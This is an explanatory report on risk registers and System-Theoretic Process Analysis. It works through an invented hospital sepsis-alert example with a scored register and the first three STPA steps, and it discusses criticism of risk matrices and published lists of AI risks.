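# Risk registers and control-structure hazard analysis: what each finds, what each misses, and how to judge coverage for AI systems

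## What risk registers and control-structure analyses are

A risk register is a list of identified risks, usually with a score, an owner and a response for each. A control-structure hazard analysis starts from a diagram of the people, organisations and programs that control a system. Analysts then ask how each command in the diagram could cause harm. The best-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

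Risk registers developed in project management and STPA in safety engineering. The two fields use some of the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system will not accept. Losses include death and injury, and Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed STPA and wrote its handbook, also count a failed mission, a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. The definition separates the system from its surroundings because engineers control only the system. At a nuclear plant, for example, the hazard is an escape of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths downwind. The plant's designers can prevent the escape, but they cannot control the wind or the location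 of the nearest city.

People often write down a failure or a cause when they mean a hazard. If a landing aircraft leaves the runway, that is a hazard, a state of the whole aircraft that may end harmlessly on grass or badly against a building. A failure is an event in one component, such as a brake giving out, that can lead to that state. A cause is anything that helps bring the state about, whether or not it is a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them until signals such as the weight on the wheels and the speed of their spin indicated a landing. Because the wheels hydroplaned, the signals did not come and the pilots could not reverse the thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. No component had failed, so a list of failures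 would not have included anything that caused this accident.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the word "hazard" more loosely. The final draft of its risk vocabulary, *Risk management* (2021), defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which would make the radioactive material a hazard even while it sits safely in the reactor. From here on, this report uses "hazard" only for a state. The same draft defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. People in safety work mostly use "risk" to mean a possible loss, together with how likely and how bad it is.

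### The risk register

The usual definition of a risk register is also ISO's. Guide 73, a vocabulary that ISO (2009) issued and has since withdrawn, defines it as a "record of information about identified risks", as quoted in the *Risk Register* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary. The glossary also includes a definition from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, which calls the register a "complete list of risks" for a company, asset or project. Anyone can check whether a document records the risks that a team identified, but nobody can tell just by reading it whether the list is complete.

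Guide 73's definition doesn't specify what a row contains. In two ISO standards for the oil and gas industry, which the IADC Lexicon also quotes, a row typically describes the risk and gives the action against it, the party responsible, a due date and the status of the work. The producers' association adds the risk's likelihood and potential consequences. A register is mainly useful for follow-up, because it puts a name beside each known problem and a manager can ask that person next month what has happened.

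The first register is hard to date. Murray (1998), in *Risk management*, an article for a project managers' magazine, described a programme that maintained a "risk register, or database", alongside a risk committee and named risk owners. Perhaps he added "or database" because he did not expect every reader to know the term. By the 2010s the term needed no explanation in British construction. Saffin and Laryea (2012), in *The use of risk registers by project managers*, interviewed ten project managers from seven organisations and found registers in general use, typically as a spreadsheet with columns for the risk, its score and the measures against it. Ten interviews cannot show how common registers are across an industry, but they do show how some managers fill them in. Nine of the ten began with a workshop or a brainstorm.

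### Control loops and the accident model behind STPA

Older safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. Engineers using this model try to break the chain somewhere, with stronger metal, a barrier or a spare component. They also assume they can study the parts of a system separately and add up the results. That assumption holds as long as each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and there is no feedback between parts. Software and human operators routinely violate both conditions.

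Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It treats a loss as the result of inadequate control, meaning that the system went outside limits that somebody or something should have enforced. A broken part is only one way this can happen.

A control structure is a diagram of all the control loops in a system, with each controller drawn above whatever it controls. It can run up through managers to regulators. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, team, organisation or program, gives commands to a process and receives information back from it. The commands are called control actions, and the information is called feedback. Feedback informs the controller's process model, which is its representation of the state of the process, such as that the runway is empty or the reactor is cool. This is a mental model in a person and the values of some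 variables in a program. The controller chooses its commands based on the process model, so even a competent controller will give bad commands if its model is false.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a shutdown to replace its catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the vessels burst even though every safety device had worked as designed.

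Analyzing the control loops reveals causes that a list of broken parts would omit. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators' displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. These problems stemmed from a false process model shared by operators and designers, who believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody repeated the tests.

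Leveson's reading of the accident is persuasive, but she made it after the fact, using her own model. It shows that control terms can describe what happened at Moerdijk, but not that analysts using a control structure would have found the reaction in advance, since they too might have believed the old tests. Leveson also claims that STAMP includes the chain-of-events model as a special case. By definition that seems right, since a corroded tank is a process that someone failed to keep within its limits. Whether the wider model helps people find more hazards is an empirical question.

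Her use of "risk" is further from the ordinary meaning. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can keep the system within its limits, not on the probability and severity of a failure, which a register's likelihood-and-impact score measures.

STPA applies the model to possible future accidents. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a stated context because the controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. One example is adding heat at Moerdijk when the reactor was already too hot. A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would happen, or why a safe command might not take effect. The missing temperature information at Moerdijk would be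 part of such a scenario.

### A record and a way of searching

A risk register and an STPA are different kinds of thing, because a register is a record of risks and STPA is a method of searching for hazards. The rows of a register don't show how the risks in them were identified. They may have come from a brainstorm, an accident report, a consultant's checklist or an STPA. The results of an STPA have to be recorded somewhere, quite possibly in a register.

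The catalogue of techniques in *Risk management* (2019), an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, makes the same distinction. It lists risk registers under techniques for recording and reporting, brainstorming under techniques for eliciting views, and techniques for identifying risk under a separate heading. It does not include STPA. Practitioners are less careful about the distinction. Saffin and Laryea quote a 2006 British contract guide that describes the register as "intended to identify potential risks", but people have to identify risks before a register can record them.

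So a fair comparison is between STPA and how people actually fill in a register, which in those interviews was mostly by sitting in a room and thinking of risks. The form of the record still matters because it affects what people look for and what they manage to write down. A structural miss is a hazard left out because of the form of the document or method, not because the analysts were careless. STPA also has a form, so it can have structural misses too.

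STPA has older alternatives, which are also methods of searching for hazards. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, describes the three most widely used. All three date from a time when engineers built mostly with mechanical and electrical parts.

- FMEA, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, takes each component or function, asks how it can fail, and traces the effect on the larger system.
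- Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of events that would produce it. If either of two pumps can fill a tank, the tank goes short only when both fail; with four possible faults in each pump, the tree yields sixteen pairs of faults that would do it.
- HAZOP, the Hazard and Operability study, began in the chemical industry. A team joins guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to quantities such as flow or pressure, and asks of each resulting deviation what could cause it and what would follow.

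Engineers have adapted all three to software, with some difficulty. A valve's maker knows that it can stick open or shut, and roughly how often it does. Teikari notes that software's failure modes are generally unknown, and that an analyst needs programming experience even to guess at them.

### Coverage, and why nobody knows its denominator

Coverage is the share of a system's hazards that an analysis has found:

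coverage = hazards found ÷ hazards that exist

Coverage is the share of a system's hazards that an analysis has found. Analysts can count the hazards they have found, but they can only estimate the total, because it includes hazards nobody has thought of. A team that has found 40 hazards has 80 per cent coverage if the system has 50, but only 10 per cent if it has 400. The team would write the same document in either case, and would very likely be just as confident in it. An accident can show that the total was larger than people thought, as the one at Moerdijk did. A year without accidents is much weaker evidence about the total, because a hazard can exist for a long time before conditions turn it into a loss.

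The total number of hazards also changes over time. At Moerdijk, the belief about the catalyst was true when chemists tested it, so a hazard analysis from that time could have correctly left out the reaction. The hazard arose later, when the composition changed.

Counts can also mislead. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards short, at about seven to ten, and leaving the detail to the unsafe control actions and scenarios beneath them. A risk register may have two hundred rows that mix hazards with causes and failures. Comparing eight hazards with two hundred rows doesn't show which analysis found more, and an analysis can name every hazard on a ward or in a plant while missing most of the ways those hazards arise. A coverage figure is useful only if its author states what they counted.

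### An invented example: a hospital's sepsis alert

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours or days, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. The hospital, software and vendor in the following example are invented, but none of the arrangements is unusual.

The hospital runs a program that gives every ward patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. The score comes from a model that the vendor trained on patient records. When the score passes a threshold, the program alerts the patient's nurse. The nurse can silence the alert or call a physician, who decides whether to order antibiotics. A hospital committee sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases of sepsis but produces more false alarms. Once a year the vendor retrains the model on the hospital's own records, which by then include patients whom staff treated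 because of an alert.

One loss here is a patient's death from sepsis that staff treated too late. The corresponding hazard is that a patient on the ward has sepsis and is not receiving antibiotics. A server crash that stops the scoring is a failure that could cause this hazard. A nurse could also cause it by silencing a correct alert after a night of false ones, even if the server, the model and the alarm are all working to specification.

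## How a risk register is filled, scored and used

A team starts a risk register by setting its scope. It then lists the risks as rows, scores them, gives each row an owner, chooses a response and reviews the whole register at intervals.

### Setting the scope and gathering rows

The scope states which system, period and losses the register covers. For the hospital's sepsis alert, a team might include the program, the wards that use it and the vendor's contract over the next year, and count patient harm, cost and data leaks as losses. A scope limited to the software would exclude the nurses who answer the alerts before the team began listing risks.

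A good row states a condition and a consequence, often in the form "if this, then that". *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis on risk assessment in the US Department of Defense, gives an example from aircraft design. If the wing's skin lacks the expected properties because the manufacturing process is hard to control, the wing will weigh 400 pounds more or pilots will have to limit their manoeuvres to 6 g instead of 7. Weak rows describe problems that have already happened or are too vague to act on, such as a row that reads only "bias".

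Most of the British project managers Saffin and Laryea interviewed began with workshops, which are good at bringing out local knowledge. A ward nurse and a database administrator in the same room will bring up false alarms and outages within minutes. Slow or undramatic causes are less likely to come up. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain why. People give dramatic events more weight than gradual changes, and they often stop looking once they have found one cause. They may also treat an event as impossible if they can't easily imagine how it could happen.

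Past incidents are the best source for recurring problems, and counting them helps with scoring later. A hospital can use its own incident reports and those of other hospitals with the same software. For AI more widely, the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. Past incidents are less useful for assessing a new system. As Leveson points out, organisations usually build a new system because the existing ones no longer suit them, so the incident records describe systems that differ from the new one.

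Interviews with specialists can reveal risks that a group does not discuss. A procurement manager may know that the vendor is short of money but have no reason to attend a workshop on sepsis. A junior pharmacist may be more willing to criticise the program in private than in front of the director who bought it.

Published lists are most useful for risks that nobody in the organization has encountered. A hospital installing its first predictive model has no incidents of its own to learn from, and its staff may not know that a model can work worse for one group of patients than for another.

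### Published lists of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository, a public database run from MIT, combines existing lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) compiled it by searching a database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that classify the risks of AI, and by following up citations and experts' suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that indicated when further reading was unlikely to find anything relevant, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts added 31 more. The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from these documents, word for word where possible.

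The MIT AI Risk Repository had about 770 entries in its first edition, of August 2024, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The latest version of the repository's paper, from March 2026, reports 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Each entry is a heading or subheading in one document, so the same risk can be counted many times, and a broad entry such as "Privacy risks" can appear alongside a narrower one about leaked information.

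Slattery and colleagues sort the entries by cause and by type of harm. They divide the harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as unequal performance across groups, overreliance and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. They suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This seems wiser than relying on any one of the 74 source documents, which cover only eight subdomains on average, and just 7 per cent of which cover multi-agent risks. Even the full checklist cannot serve as the denominator in a coverage figure, because it contains only the risks that the documents' writers had thought of.

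The repository gives no likelihoods or severities and does not record how risks interact. It also leaves out documents about a single sector. Slattery and colleagues advise people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, to consult that field's own lists, as the sepsis team would have to do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much shorter list. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, defines twelve risks:

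- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or outputs that are too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much and distrusting it without reason
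- damage to information integrity, for instance through large-scale disinformation
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which covers parts and data from suppliers that nobody can trace or has vetted properly

NIST drew on a public working group and public comments. It included only risks for which evidence already existed and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. The entries are therefore well supported, but they become outdated. For example, the profile cites research in which language models from 2024 or earlier gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine provides.

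The July 2024 profile is the latest edition, but its parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent document. If NIST makes similar cuts to the profile, a team that copies its register's rows from the profile could lose some of them for reasons unrelated to evidence.

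NIST wrote the profile for AI that generates content such as text or images, whereas the sepsis program predicts an illness. Several of the profile's entries still apply to the program, including bias, privacy and human-AI configuration.

### Scoring

The team then scores each row for likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two numbers to get a score from 1 to 25. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and its cells are usually green, amber or red. Julian Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, defends matrices because they direct managers to the most serious risks.

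In principle, the likelihoods come from engineering data, but Gregorian and Yoo's interviews suggest that in some defence programmes they are entirely subjective, because experimental parts have no failure records and the programme manager has to make the estimates up.

The hospital in the invented example uses these scales:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | No harm to patients, or a cost under £1,000 |
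| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | Delay or discomfort, or £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 10 years | Temporary harm, or £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | A death or permanent injury, or £100,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | More than 10 times a year | Several deaths, or over £1 million |

Suppose a leak of patient records would happen about once in 12 years and cost £900,000 in fines and compensation. It scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Suppose also that the data feed to the alert fails twice a year, and each failure costs £1,500 in overtime while nurses check patients by hand. This scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Both risks have an overall score of 8, but on average the leaks cost £75,000 a year and the outages £3,000.

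Outages and leaks also need different handling. The ward can pay for outages from its operating budget. Years may pass without a leak, but one would cost £900,000 at once, so the hospital needs insurance or a reserve.

### Criticism of the risk matrix, and its defence

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. On the hospital's scales, a score of 8 can stand for any average loss from £1,000 to £100,000 a year. The term comes from Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which is still debated. Cox also writes in the abstract, which Julian Talbot quotes, that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

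The ranking can even be worse than chance when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, a pattern that Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, calls quite common. For example, suppose a small matrix scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 "low" because both numbers are low, and a risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 "medium" because one number is high. But the expected loss, likelihood times impact, is 0.14 for the "low" risk and only 0.065 for the "medium" one. Among risks whose likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

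Multiplying the levels causes a further error. Levels from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means that they only give an order, so a 4 need not be twice a 2. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, criticises a sample matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority because its numbers imply that a remote, hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable, major one.

Each level on the hospital's scales covers values ten times larger than the level below, so the team should add the levels instead of multiplying them. The pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 all add up to 6, and they represent the same range of average loss if the open-ended levels also span a factor of ten. But their products are 5, 8 and 9, so multiplying gives a rare catastrophe little more than half the score of a middling problem with the same average loss.

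People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which makes the resolution worse. If nobody chooses 1 or 5, only nine of a matrix's 25 cells are in use. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, which examined 30 papers that promote matrices as best practice, lists this tendency, called centring bias, among the known defects of matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

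Leveson objects mainly to what people put into the matrix. She and her colleagues applied STPA to an upgraded Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter, and compared the results with the official safety assessment. The assessors had scored component failures, such as "loss of displayed flight state information", but not the hazards those failures could lead to, such as the crew losing control of the aircraft. They rated the loss of flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and the only protections they considered were spare hardware and rigorous software development. Spare hardware helps when a part wears out, but software does not wear out. Rigorous development does not help if the requirements are wrong, and Leveson attributes almost all accidents involving software to flawed requirements.

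Scoring failures one at a time also hides combinations. A crew may cope with losing either its altitude or its airspeed reading, but not both in fog. An accident can also happen without anything breaking, as in the wet-runway landing. The official assessment covered a breakdown of the auxiliary power unit, which the helicopter needs to de-ice its rotor blades if a generator stops. STPA also found a case where the unit works but the crew does not switch it on.

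Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and she was comparing her own method with someone else's. She also knows of no scientific evaluation of how accurate risk matrices are. Her distinction between failures and hazards holds regardless. She proposes keeping the matrix but using it to score hazards, with likelihood estimated from the strength of the controls against them. She acknowledges that this assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. Estimating likelihood this way still involves judgement, but a reviewer can at least inspect the controls.

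Julian Talbot replies that Cox's paper calls for caution with risk matrices, not for abolishing them. Cox advises using them "only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". One such judgement in the hospital's scales is that a death belongs on the same level as a bill of £100,000. Talbot also objects that Cox's example defined its consequences poorly and its likelihoods hardly at all. Better definitions would help two people put the same risk in the same cell, but they would not fix range compression, which comes from the width of the cells.

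A better defence is his remark that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Some of the managers Gregorian and Yoo interviewed also liked matrices because everyone understands them. Krisper's alternative needs numbers, so if a manager has made up the likelihoods, an exact calculation will only hide the guesswork. A reasonable compromise is to use scores to decide what to discuss first and to keep the estimates behind them in the same row, because a finance director learns much more from "£900,000, about once in 12 years" than from "8".

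### Owners, responses and review

Each row needs an owner, preferably one named person with the authority and budget to act. A committee makes a poor owner because each member can assume that another is handling the risk.

The owner then chooses a response, usually to avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The hospital could avoid some risk by not using the alert on wards where it performs badly, or transfer some of the cost of a data leak to an insurer. Reducing a risk requires controls. Leveson suggests ranking them, with designs that eliminate the cause first, then designs that make it rarer, then ways of detecting it and limiting the damage. Training and procedures come last, though they are tempting because they are cheap and easy to mark as done.

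Many teams score the row again to show the risk that remains after the response. They can easily lower this second score without reducing the risk. Leveson found that people assessing risk often assume operators will notice a problem and react correctly. Teams make the same assumption when their score relies on a tired nurse to do so at four in the morning.

Teams commonly review a register every month or quarter, and after an incident. They close rows that no longer apply, follow up on overdue work and add what they have learned. An AI system needs extra reviews because, as Slattery and colleagues note, developers keep retraining and updating models after deployment. The sepsis team should review its register whenever the vendor retrains the model.

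### A register for the sepsis alert

A competent team at the invented hospital might produce the following register. L is likelihood and I is impact.

| Risk | Where the row came from | L | I | Score | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases: if the model gives a septic patient a low score, treatment starts late and the patient may die | Workshop | 4 | 4 | 16 | Medical director | Reduce: keep routine nursing checks; review missed cases monthly |
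| Biased performance: if the model is less accurate for some groups, their treatment starts later | Published lists | 3 | 4 | 12 | Head of data | Reduce: test accuracy by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Faulty update: if an update contains an error, scores are wrong until someone notices | Incident log | 3 | 4 | 12 | Clinical systems manager | Reduce: test each update on old records |
| Untrained staff: if temporary nurses do not know the program, they respond slowly | Workshop | 4 | 3 | 12 | Ward managers | Reduce: short course before the first shift |
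| False alarms: if the program alerts for patients without sepsis, nurses lose time | Workshop | 5 | 2 | 10 | Director of nursing | Accept up to an agreed rate |
| Ransomware: if criminals lock the hospital's network, the alert and the patient records go down together | Interview with head of security | 2 | 5 | 10 | Head of security | Reduce: offline backups; rehearse working on paper |
| Falling accuracy: if the mix of patients changes, the model becomes less accurate | Published lists | 3 | 3 | 9 | Head of data | Reduce: annual retraining by the vendor |
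| Data outage: if the data feed fails, nurses have to check patients by hand | Incident log | 4 | 2 | 8 | Head of IT | Reduce: second data feed |
| Privacy breach: if patient records leak, the hospital pays fines and compensation | Published lists | 2 | 4 | 8 | Data protection officer | Reduce and transfer: encryption; insurance |
| Vendor insolvency: if the vendor fails, support and updates stop | Interview with procurement manager | 2 | 3 | 6 | Procurement manager | Reduce: contract gives the hospital the source code |

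The row on biased performance came from the published lists, and the workshop might well have missed it. The lists would probably not have produced the row on the insolvent vendor, because none of the repository's 24 subdomains covers a supplier going out of business. The nearest entry on NIST's list is about how well an organisation vets its suppliers.

The outage row shows how much a score depends on which outcome people have in mind. Outages usually lead to overtime, so the team gave an impact of 2. If an outage hid a septic patient who then died, the impact would be 4 and the score 16, tying with missed cases at the top of the register. According to Leveson, scoring the worst case makes every row severe, but scoring the expected case may be too optimistic. This team scored missed cases by a bad outcome and outages by the usual one. That inconsistency can easily arise when different people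 supply the rows.

### What registers do well

The form of a register causes it to miss some hazards, but most of these ten rows are worth having. Several describe problems, such as outages and faulty updates, that the hospital can foresee without a model of the system. It has had them before and will have them again, and a log of past incidents gives a fair idea of how often.

Outside events are also easy to add to a register. An entry for a bankruptcy, a flood or a ransomware attack needs only a sentence, whether or not anyone inside the hospital could have prevented the event.

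Naming an owner for each risk is probably the most practical benefit, since it lets managers follow up. If the data feed keeps failing, they can ask the head of IT about the second feed.

The same row helps with the budget. If a second feed costs £5,000 a year and outages cost £3,000, the feed won't pay for itself in saved overtime. The head of IT would have to justify it on patient safety, which means estimating how often an outage delays treatment.

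A common format also lets the hospital's board compare the risks from the sepsis alert with those from a leaking roof or a shortage of midwives. The comparison is rough, and it fails if one department scores the worst case and another the typical case, but the board needs some way to divide its money among these risks.

Finally, a register takes little effort to produce. The hospital could draft this one with an afternoon's workshop, a few interviews and a spreadsheet, and its staff would need very little training to read it.

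## How a control-structure analysis is done

The hospital's register began with a list of risks. A team doing STPA on the same sepsis alert starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then works out who gives which commands, and only then asks what could go wrong. Teams follow the four steps in order, but they often return to an earlier step when they find something later that is inconsistent with it.

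### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. At the hospital this gives three:

- L1: a patient dies or suffers permanent harm from sepsis
- L2: a patient suffers harm from antibiotics that they did not need
- L3: a patient suffers harm from some other problem on the ward that staff did not attend to in time

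The team leaves out leaks of patient data because the hospital deals with those elsewhere. It records this decision so that nobody later mistakes it for an oversight.

The team also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. The hospital can't rewrite the vendor's model, but it does choose which records to supply and what the contract requires, so the vendor belongs inside. This is the most important choice in the example, because if the team drew the boundary around the hospital alone, it would treat each new model as an outside input and nobody would ask how the vendor had made it.

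The hazards follow from the losses:

- H1: a patient on the ward has sepsis and is not receiving antibiotics (L1)
- H2: a patient on the ward is receiving antibiotics that they do not need (L2)
- H3: a patient on the ward is not getting the nursing care that they need (L1, L3)

The team writes a constraint by inverting a hazard, so H1 becomes "a patient on the ward who has sepsis must be receiving antibiotics". Nobody could satisfy that, because sepsis begins before anyone can know about it, so the clinicians have to add a time limit, which this team sets at one hour. A further constraint covers the case where the hazard has already arisen. If a patient has had untreated sepsis for more than an hour, staff must find out and treat them before their organs fail. Neither constraint mentions an alert. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a solution into a constraint, since the team may then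 overlook better ones, such as more frequent nursing rounds.

Beginners often make three mistakes when defining hazards. The first is to list a cause as a hazard. "The model gives a septic patient a low score" is a cause, and a team that starts from it will search for faults in the model and may never consider the nurse who silences a correct alert. The second is to write a hazard such as "The alert is in an unsafe state", which is circular because the hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means. The third is to list a state that the system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but an airline can't operate without flight, so being in flight isn't a hazard. Neither is "a nurse relies on the alert", because the hospital bought the software so that nurses could rely on it.

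### Step two: the control structure

Teams can often draw most of the control structure from documents that already exist. In a class that they taught in March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, had participants read a primer for engineers on call and look for controlled processes, controllers, control actions and feedback. The same exercise on the hospital's alert policy might produce this table:

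| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert software | Alerts the nurse | Nurse | Vital signs and blood results; whether the nurse has silenced the alert |
| Nurse | Silences the alert | Alert software | The alert; the nurse's own view of the patient |
| Nurse | Calls the physician | Physician | The physician's reply; the patient's condition |
| Physician | Orders antibiotics | The patient's treatment | The nurse's report; an examination; blood results |
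| Hospital committee | Sets the threshold | Alert software | Monthly totals of alerts and of silenced alerts |
| Vendor | Deploys a retrained model | Alert software | The hospital's patient records, once a year |

An entry in the table means only that a channel exists. The physician can order an antibiotic, but the pharmacy may have run out of it or the nurse may not see the order. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not assume that commands are obeyed, because finding out how they fail to be carried out is a large part of the analysis.

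Two of the six entries, the nurse's call to the physician and the software's alert to the nurse, are arguably feedback rather than control actions. In a control structure, controllers have authority over whatever they control, and nurses don't have authority over physicians. A pilot who declares an emergency likewise gets a response from air traffic control without being in charge of it. The same doubt applies to the alert. This team counts both as control actions because each was designed to make a person do something. According to Leveson and Thomas, the choice rarely changes the results. If the team labelled the call as feedback, it would consider a missing call in step four, when it looked for missing feedback, instead of in step three.

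Next, the team checks whether each controller gets the information it needs. For each responsibility, the team asks what the controller must know to carry it out, then looks for feedback that provides that information. The committee is responsible for keeping both missed cases and false alarms within agreed limits. It therefore needs to know how many septic patients the software is missing, but its monthly totals include only patients for whom the software issued an alert. Under the register, the medical director is responsible for reviewing missed cases each month, but the results of that review do not go to the committee.

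Gaps like this are common in software too. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a four-box control structure in which one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions. The team noticed as soon as it drew the diagram. Holthaus finds that developers usually design the command path carefully but spend much less time, or none, on the feedback.

Deciding how much detail to include takes judgement. A typical structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, though Holthaus says teams can do useful work with fewer, and he found the right level of detail hard to teach in a two-day workshop. Leveson and Thomas start with a few broad boxes and split them where necessary. In the hospital's table, "Nurse" stands for dozens of people on different shifts. That is fine at first, but it leaves out handovers, and a day nurse may have silenced an alert that the night nurse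 never hears about. A team worried about handovers should therefore split the box in two.

A missing action is more serious than a missing box because nobody will ask questions about it. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a commercial sepsis model in April 2020 because patients with COVID-19 were setting off so many false alerts. The invented hospital could do the same, but "switches off the alert" is not in the table. This team treats it as an extreme case of setting the threshold, because a threshold that no score can reach has the same effect. Another team might reasonably give it its own row.

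Real hospitals also differ in whether the alert goes to nurses, physicians or a rapid response team. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of such systems, finds that the literature deals inconsistently with who receives alerts, the alert threshold and the burden of alerts. A hospital therefore can't copy its control structure from a published study and has to ask its own staff.

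That makes the choice of participants important. Theo Klein, an engineer at Google, calls STPA a "question-prompting engine" that people drive (*The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a Google podcast episode). How useful the questions are depends on who is available to answer them. The hospital needs a ward nurse, a physician, a member of the committee and somebody who has used STPA before. It also needs an engineer from the vendor, because probably nobody at the hospital knows how the vendor decides which patients in the records had sepsis.

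### Step three: the 24 questions

For each control action, the team asks whether it could be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if it lasts for some time, to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Applying these four questions to six control actions gives a table of 24 cells. The letters in brackets show which hazard each unsafe control action leads to.

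| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts nurse | No alert while a patient has untreated sepsis (H1) | Alert for a patient without sepsis while another patient urgently needs the nurse (H3) | Alert comes more than an hour after sepsis begins (H1) | Alert clears itself before a nurse has seen it, while the patient still has untreated sepsis (H1) |
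| Nurse silences alert | Nurse leaves an alert sounding for a patient already on treatment, and it drowns out one for a second patient with sepsis (H1) | Nurse silences the alert while the patient has untreated sepsis (H1) | Nurse silences the alert before examining a patient who has sepsis (H1) | Silence continues after the patient gets worse (H1) |
| Nurse calls physician | No call when a patient has untreated sepsis (H1) | Call about a patient without sepsis while the physician is treating someone who has it (H1) | Call comes after the drug round, when a septic patient has already waited an hour (H1) | Does not apply |
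| Physician orders antibiotics | No order when a patient has sepsis (H1) | Order for a patient who has no bacterial infection (H2) | Order takes effect before the nurse has drawn blood to identify the bacteria | Order ends while the patient is still septic (H1), or continues after the infection has gone (H2) |
| Committee sets threshold | No new threshold when an epidemic is causing a flood of false alerts (H3) | Committee raises the threshold when many septic patients on the ward have low scores (H1) | New threshold takes effect while the old model, which needs a different one, is still running (H1) | Does not apply |
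| Vendor deploys retrained model | No new model after the hospital changes the way it records illnesses (H1, H3) | Vendor deploys a model that scores some septic patients below the threshold (H1) | New model starts before the committee has chosen a threshold for it (H1, H3) | Does not apply |

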